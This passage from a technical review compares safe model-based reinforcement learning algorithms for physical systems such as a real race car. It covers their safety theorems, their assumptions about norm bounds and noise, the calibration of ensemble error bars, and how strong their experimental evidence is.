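The comparison doesn't show that a separate constraint for each sampled model is better than other ways to allow for uncertainty. A cost penalty or a lower budget for the mean model might have prevented the same violations. A more direct test would lower the mean-only variant's budget until that variant was as safe as SBSRL. If SBSRL still earned more reward, this would show that the sampled models make the agent more cautious where caution is needed.

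The safety proof relies on one sampled model being close to the true dynamics, and the comparison does not test this either. An agent can stay safe even if none of the sampled models is close, as long as one of them predicts a cost at least as high as the real one.

### The race car

For the real car, Vignola and colleagues used the neural version with five networks. The car has seven state coordinates and two controls. To compensate for delays, the program combined five successive measurements of all nine, giving 45 numbers. The budget of 15, measured in kinetic energy lost in collisions, allowed the car to touch the tyres lightly but not to hit them hard.

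A safe but mediocre policy first drove the car for 25,000 steps. SBSRL trained its networks and its first policy on these data, then learned on the car for 75 episodes. Vignola and colleagues repeated this with three random seeds. The only baseline was the mean-only variant, which started from the same networks and cost estimates.

SBSRL earned more reward than the policy it started from, and its average measured cost stayed within budget throughout. The mean-only variant had higher costs during training. These results agree with the simulations and show that the method can run on a fast physical system with delays.

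But three seeds give little evidence about rare crashes. If a policy hit the tyres hard in one run out of twenty, three runs would include no hard collision 86% of the time. All 225 episodes together are stronger evidence of how often the car crashed during training, but because the policy kept changing, they can't establish that each policy was within budget.

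## What the methods guarantee and what they cost, compared

The table compares nine of the algorithms. The finite-sample controller is the one by Prajapat and colleagues that calculates how many random functions it needs.

| Method | Limit on | Safety theorem | Prior knowledge | Reward guarantee | Computation | Did the proved version run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPSi | Every state | No violations | Initial controller, noise bound, ensemble unbiased where it is certain | None | 0.04–26 s per action | No |
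| Dyna-SAuR | Every state | None | Data from an initial controller | None | 40 min–7 h per filter, then a fast check | No theorem |
| SageDynX | Every state | No violations in one continuous run | Safe set with a controller, norm bound, noise bound | Final policy | 32 ms per plan (car) | No |
| Finite-sample controller | Every state | No violations in one continuous run | Valid first plan, norm bound, noise bound | None | 105 ms per solver iteration (pendulum) | Nearly |
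| CAP | Average cost | Every trained policy within budget | Valid error bounds | None | Planning in the model | No |
| DOPE | Average cost | Every policy within budget | Baseline policy with known cost | All of training | One linear program per episode | Nearly |
| ActSafe | Average cost | Every policy within budget | Set of safe policies, norm bound | Final policy | Planning or training in the model | No |
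| SOOPER | Average cost | Every episode within budget, but the proof has a gap | Fallback policy, norm bound | All of training | Training in the model, then a fast check | No |
| SBSRL | Average cost | Every policy within budget | Policy safe under all initially allowed dynamics, norm bound | Final policy | One cost estimate per sampled model | No |

Only DOPE and the finite-sample controller ran in nearly the form their designers proved safe, both on very small problems. For larger systems, the constants in the theorems are too large to use, so designers replaced them with smaller numbers or used an ensemble instead of a GP.

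The reward guarantees also use different benchmarks. ActSafe and SBSRL guarantee a final policy close to the best one the agent can reach through small safe changes. The guarantees for DOPE and SOOPER compare every episode with the best safe policy, though SOOPER's theorem needs strong assumptions about the fallback policy. As and colleagues object to safety filters because the filters can make exploration arbitrarily bad, which rules out a reward guarantee.

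### Average cost against every state

The most important difference in the table is between a limit on expected cost and a limit that applies in every state. Frauenknecht and colleagues argue that a limit on expected cost encourages safe behaviour without enforcing it, which they consider insufficient for many applications. Wendl and colleagues chose expected cost because it can express several other notions of safety.

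An expected-cost guarantee can make accidents unlikely over many episodes if the budget is small enough. Suppose each collision has a cost of 1. The probability of a collision in an episode is then at most the expected cost. A budget of 0.1 per episode allows an average of 7.5 collisions over 75 episodes. A budget of 0.05/75, or about 0.00067, is enough for at least a 95% chance of no collisions in all 75. The allowance for model error must then fit within a budget 150 times smaller than 0.1.

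The theorems about state constraints cover every step of a run, but most of them assume that the noise never exceeds a known bound. An engineer can rarely be sure of such a bound for a real vehicle. If a gust of wind exceeds it even once, the assumption fails and the theorem no longer covers the run, so the vehicle could still violate a constraint.

The better limit depends on the harm. A race car can touch a tyre lightly many times, so a budget on lost kinetic energy makes sense. A drone flying near people needs a limit on every state. Vignola and colleagues list limits on every state as future work for their approach, along with general policies and high-dimensional systems.

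The two kinds of limit also make published results hard to compare. In the Safety Gym benchmark, ActSafe had a cost budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode. If each step in a hazard zone uses 1 unit of that budget, a policy can spend 25 steps in hazard zones and still count as safe, while a test of a safety filter would count those steps as 25 violations.

### How much of the budget each method withholds

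A cost penalty and a set of sampled models both reserve part of the budget for model error. To compare them, take an episode of $T = 50$ steps with $C_{\max} = 1$, noise $\sigma_w = 0.1$, $\beta = 2$ and two state coordinates. The return-gap inequality multiplies the accumulated uncertainty by

$$\frac{C_{\max}\,T\,\beta}{\sigma_w} = \frac{1 \cdot 50 \cdot 2}{0.1} = 1000.$$

If the uncertainty $s_n$ averages 0.001 per step, it adds up to 0.05 over the episode, and the penalty is 50. This is the largest total cost an episode can have, so the bound gives no information. Even a policy with a predicted cost of zero would fail any budget below 50.

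The penalty falls as the agent collects data. With a budget of 5 and a predicted cost of 1, the penalty can be at most 4, which requires an average uncertainty of no more than 0.00008. If the agent had to learn each input separately, reaching that level would take about 3 million measurements per input, compared with 20,000 for an uncertainty of 0.001.

SBSRL instead lowers the budget by a fixed margin. If one sampled model is within $\zeta = 0.00001$ of the true dynamics in each coordinate, the margin is

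$$\Delta_\zeta = \frac{\zeta\sqrt{d_x}\,T^2 C_{\max}}{\sigma_w} = \frac{0.00001 \cdot \sqrt{2} \cdot 2500}{0.1} \approx 0.35.$$

This is far less than 50, but the required number of samples is enormous. The next table gives a lower bound on that number for $B = 1$, $k(z,z) = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. The bound is based only on the chance that a sampled function is close at a single input, whereas the theorem requires it to be close everywhere.

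| Tolerance $\zeta$ | Margin withheld | Samples needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 35 | 13 million |
| 0.0001 | 3.5 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.00001 | 0.35 | 130 billion |
| 0.000001 | 0.035 | 13 trillion |

Each tenfold cut in the margin requires at least 100 times as many samples. If the dynamics had five unrelated values per coordinate instead of one, the factor would be 10 billion. The budget of 0.00067 that rules out collisions requires at least about 36 quadrillion samples.

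Sampling reserves part of the cost budget in addition to the margin of 0.35. Suppose the budget is 5, the mean model predicts a cost of 1, and the highest prediction among the sampled models is 4. The policy passes, but 3 of the budget is taken up by disagreement between the models. This amount shrinks with more data, as the penalty does. The advantage of sampling is that the agent simulates the consequences of each model error, whereas the penalty assumes that any error could lead to the maximum cost from then on.

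Choosing $\beta = 2$ also favours the penalty. For $\delta = 0.05$ and two coordinates, the formula for $\beta_n$ gives at least 3.06 once the agent has data, even if $B$ and the information gain are both zero.

Implementations relax both methods because the theoretical versions are too strict to use. With the theoretical penalty, no policy satisfies the safety constraint. With 30 sampled models, the theorem would require a margin of about 14,000, even for $B = 0$, while the largest possible cost is 50. Designers therefore tune the penalty coefficient or the margin by experiment. Vignola and colleagues found that SBSRL stayed safe in their GP experiments with a smaller margin than ActSafe needed.

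### Why nobody can look up the norm bound

Most of the theorems that use a GP assume the user knows the norm bound $B$. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) examines this assumption in a simpler setting, safe Bayesian optimisation, which tunes a controller by trial and error and must avoid settings that perform below a threshold. SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm for this, uses the same norm bound and the same kind of GP error bars as ActSafe and SBSRL.

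The first experiment tested a common shortcut, fixing $\beta$ at 2 instead of calculating it. It used 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and 10,000 noisy datasets for each. On average, the true function left the error band somewhere in 2,727 of the 10,000 datasets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the shortcut worked well for some functions and very badly for others. All the data came from one quarter of the range, but the test covered the whole range. An agent that has explored only a small region is in the same situation.

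They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function:

| How SafeOpt set its error bars | Runs with an unsafe trial |
|---|---|
| $\beta$ fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Correct formula, true norm | 0 |
| Correct formula, norm set to 2.5 | 1,338 |

The third row shows that a correct formula does not help if $B$ is too low. The user asked for a failure probability of 1%, but more than 13% of runs failed.

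Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns engineering knowledge into a number. For many kernels, for example, the norm is a weighted integral over the function's frequencies, with more weight on high ones, so wiggly functions have large norms. But an engineer who knows a car's mass and tyre grip still can't calculate $B$ from this. Choosing a very large $B$ instead may make the error bars so wide that the agent can't explore, and it's unclear how large a cautious value would have to be.

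*Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) still calls it an open problem to find a reliable bound $B$ on the true function's norm that isn't too conservative. It suggests multiplying the learned function's norm by a safety factor. The smallest-norm function that fits noise-free data exactly never has a larger norm than the true function. Such data can therefore prove that a chosen $B$ is too small, but not that it is large enough.

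### Three attempts to do without it

Fiedler and colleagues propose replacing the norm bound with two limits that engineers find easier to interpret: $L$, on how fast performance changes with the settings, and $E$, on the measurement noise. Suppose a controller setting scored 8, the safety threshold is 5, $E = 0.5$ and $L = 2$. The true score is at least 7.5 and falls by at most 2 per unit of distance, so every setting within 1.25 is safe. This guarantee is certain if both limits are correct. The GP is used only to choose which safe setting to try next, so its error bars can be wrong without causing an unsafe trial.

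*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests physical knowledge and accurate simulators as sources for $L$. The method is not guaranteed to explore well, and an overestimate of $L$ can stop exploration almost immediately, as it did for SEE, Yang and colleagues' algorithm.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimates the norm from data. Its algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements, calculates the norm of each, and uses one of the largest values as $B$. In a test on 200 functions with known norms, the estimate was too low only twice. The algorithm also tuned the controller of a real pendulum over 30 trials, none of which were unsafe.

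The safety theorem assumes that the norm of the true function comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample from the distribution that produces the true function in practice. Scenario optimisation has the same weakness when the unknown system is a single fixed car. The 200 test functions were also artificial, so the low error rate may not carry over to real systems. Tokmak and colleagues add that estimating $L$ is about as hard as estimating the norm, which weakens the case for the first remedy when no physical model is available.

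*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) makes weaker assumptions about the function but needs better data. The method fits functions to increasingly dense grids of measurements. The norm of the fitted function rises towards the true norm, and for many kernels the remaining difference shrinks like a power of the grid spacing. For example, if the squared norm goes from 12 to 15 to 16.5 with each halving of the spacing, the increases are 3 and 1.5, so the next ones should be 0.75, 0.375 and so on. The squared norm then approaches 18, and the norm about 4.2.

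This method needs safe, noise-free measurements across the whole range of inputs. That is realistic when the function is a controller that a computer can evaluate anywhere, but the method doesn't help an agent that can't yet enter part of the state space. The method also excludes the squared exponential kernel, because the necessary theory is missing. Wenzel and colleagues write that no general solution exists so far.

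### Other assumptions that the theorems share

The choice of kernel is also an assumption. A kernel has settings, such as the distance over which function values stay similar. If this distance is wrong, the true function may lie outside the kernel's function space, and then no finite $B$ is correct. In practice, programs often adjust these settings while learning, and Fiedler and colleagues note that theory for this is only slowly emerging.

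The proofs for ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL use Gaussian noise to help justify the error bars and to divide by $\sigma_w$ in the return-gap inequality. Recent work relaxes the assumption for the error bars. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) derives tight error bars for functions with several outputs when the noise has a known limit. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) compares three kinds of error bars in a safe-control task. The controller succeeded least often with the oldest kind, from 2013, and the new bars did best when there was plenty of data. The choice of formula can therefore make a large practical difference, but the return-gap inequality still needs Gaussian noise even with better error bars.

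The theorems also assume that the true dynamics $f^*$ are fixed. On a real car, the tyres wear and the battery runs down, so old data may no longer describe how the car behaves. The GP's error bars don't grow as the data ages, because the formula doesn't account for when each measurement was taken. This may not matter for a few minutes of driving, but it probably would for a robot that learns over months.

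### Are an ensemble's error bars right where there is no data?

The larger experiments avoid the norm bound by using ensembles, but nothing ensures that the networks' predictions differ where data are missing. There is limited direct evidence from 2025 and 2026 on how reliable their error bars are there. Vignola and colleagues write that networks trained from scratch are typically poorly calibrated at first, and they describe the ensemble version of SBSRL as a heuristic. They prepare it with recorded data, but report its rewards and costs, not how often the true next state lay within its predicted range. Frauenknecht and colleagues argue that UPSi's assumption of negligible bias typically holds if the networks are large enough. They blame the frequent failures of X-MPSC, the earlier ensemble filter, on plans that exploit the model where it is uncertain.

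The most direct check was on Dyna-SAuR's cart, where the errors were small at every tested input that the ensemble classified as certain. This supports using disagreement as a yes-or-no test of whether to trust the model. It doesn't show that the size of the disagreement matches the size of the error, which a cost penalty requires.

Wendl et al. and As et al. both point to recalibration as a way to correct a neural network's error bars, citing a 2018 method by Kuleshov et al. The method compares the network's predictions with data the network has not seen. If the 90% error bars contain only 70% of the observed outcomes, the method adjusts the bars until they contain about 90%.

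Recalibration corrects the average coverage over data that resemble the test data, but the theorems need error bars that hold at every input, including those the agent has never visited. Suppose the error bars fail for the 5% of test data that come from close to the tyres and hold for the rest. Overall coverage is 95%, so recalibration does not detect the failure, and a policy that drives close to the tyres would rely on error bars that are wrong there.

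Recalibration also can't fix an ensemble whose members agree on a wrong prediction. If five networks agree to within 0.001 but are all wrong by 0.1, their error bars must grow a hundredfold. Applying that factor everywhere would make the model useless where it is accurate. A more informative test would be to remove all data from one region, train the ensemble on the rest, and check its error bars in the missing region.

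### How strong is the experimental record?

Most experiments use few training runs. For an experiment in which every run stays safe, the table gives the highest failure rate at which that result would still have at least a 5% probability.

| Safe runs, no failures | Failure rate that is still plausible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |

The real-car experiments used three runs for SBSRL and five for SOOPER. SBSRL's simulated tasks used 25 runs, but these all started from the same recorded data. Experiments with only a few runs can miss failures. SafeOpt failed in 13% of runs when the norm was set too low, and at that rate five runs would all be safe 49% of the time. Fiedler and colleagues detected the problem because they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times.

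Averaging can hide further violations. The theorems require every policy to stay within budget, but plots usually show the mean over several training runs. With a budget of 15, three runs with costs of 8, 9 and 26 have a mean of 14.3, so the plot would hide the third run's violation. Each cost is also an estimate. If a policy collides in 20% of its drives and the budget allows 10%, there is a 33% chance that five test drives include no collision. With 128 drives, as in SOOPER's simulations, the policy would almost never appear to be within budget.

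Violation counts often also exclude the initial data, as they did for Dyna-SAuR and the image version of ActSafe. In the real-car experiments, SOOPER and SBSRL started with a policy that was already safe. These experiments therefore show that an agent can improve safely once it has a reasonable model or policy, but not that it can acquire that model or policy safely.

The benchmarks also overlap, since ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL all use tasks from Safety Gym and the RWRL collection. The physics in these simulators is deterministic unless someone adds noise. With $\sigma_w = 0$, the return-gap inequality gives no bound, so the theorems do not cover the standard tasks used to illustrate them. The designers of each benchmark also chose where to place the hazards and what cost to assign them. Good results on several of these tasks are weaker evidence than the same results on systems that different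 people built for different purposes.

The hardware evidence for SOOPER and SBSRL comes from one setup, because Vignola and colleagues followed the race-car experiment of Wendl and colleagues. Frauenknecht and colleagues tested UPSi only in simulation, as did Eisele and colleagues with Dyna-SAuR. Predictive safety filters have worked on real systems, but typically with models that engineers derived from physics.

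Many of the papers also share authors. Yarden As and Andreas Krause co-wrote the papers on ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL, and Krause also co-wrote those on SageDynX and the sample bound. Bernd Frauenknecht worked on both UPSi and Dyna-SAuR. When Vignola and colleagues compared SBSRL with SOOPER, for example, their team included SOOPER's first author, so a badly implemented baseline is less likely. But the same people often chose the tasks, tuned the programs and decided what to count as a violation.

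Outside groups have tested a few of the algorithms. Yu and colleagues, none of whom co-wrote the original DOPE paper, corrected its proof and also ran the algorithm without a violation. Frauenknecht and colleagues found that X-MPSC failed often, though they were testing it as a competitor to their own filter. There seem to be no independent replications yet of SOOPER, SBSRL, UPSi or Dyna-SAuR, all of which appeared in 2026. Vignola and colleagues partially replicated ActSafe in their comparison, but two of them also co-wrote the original paper, and the comparison covers only the pendulum and the cart-pole.
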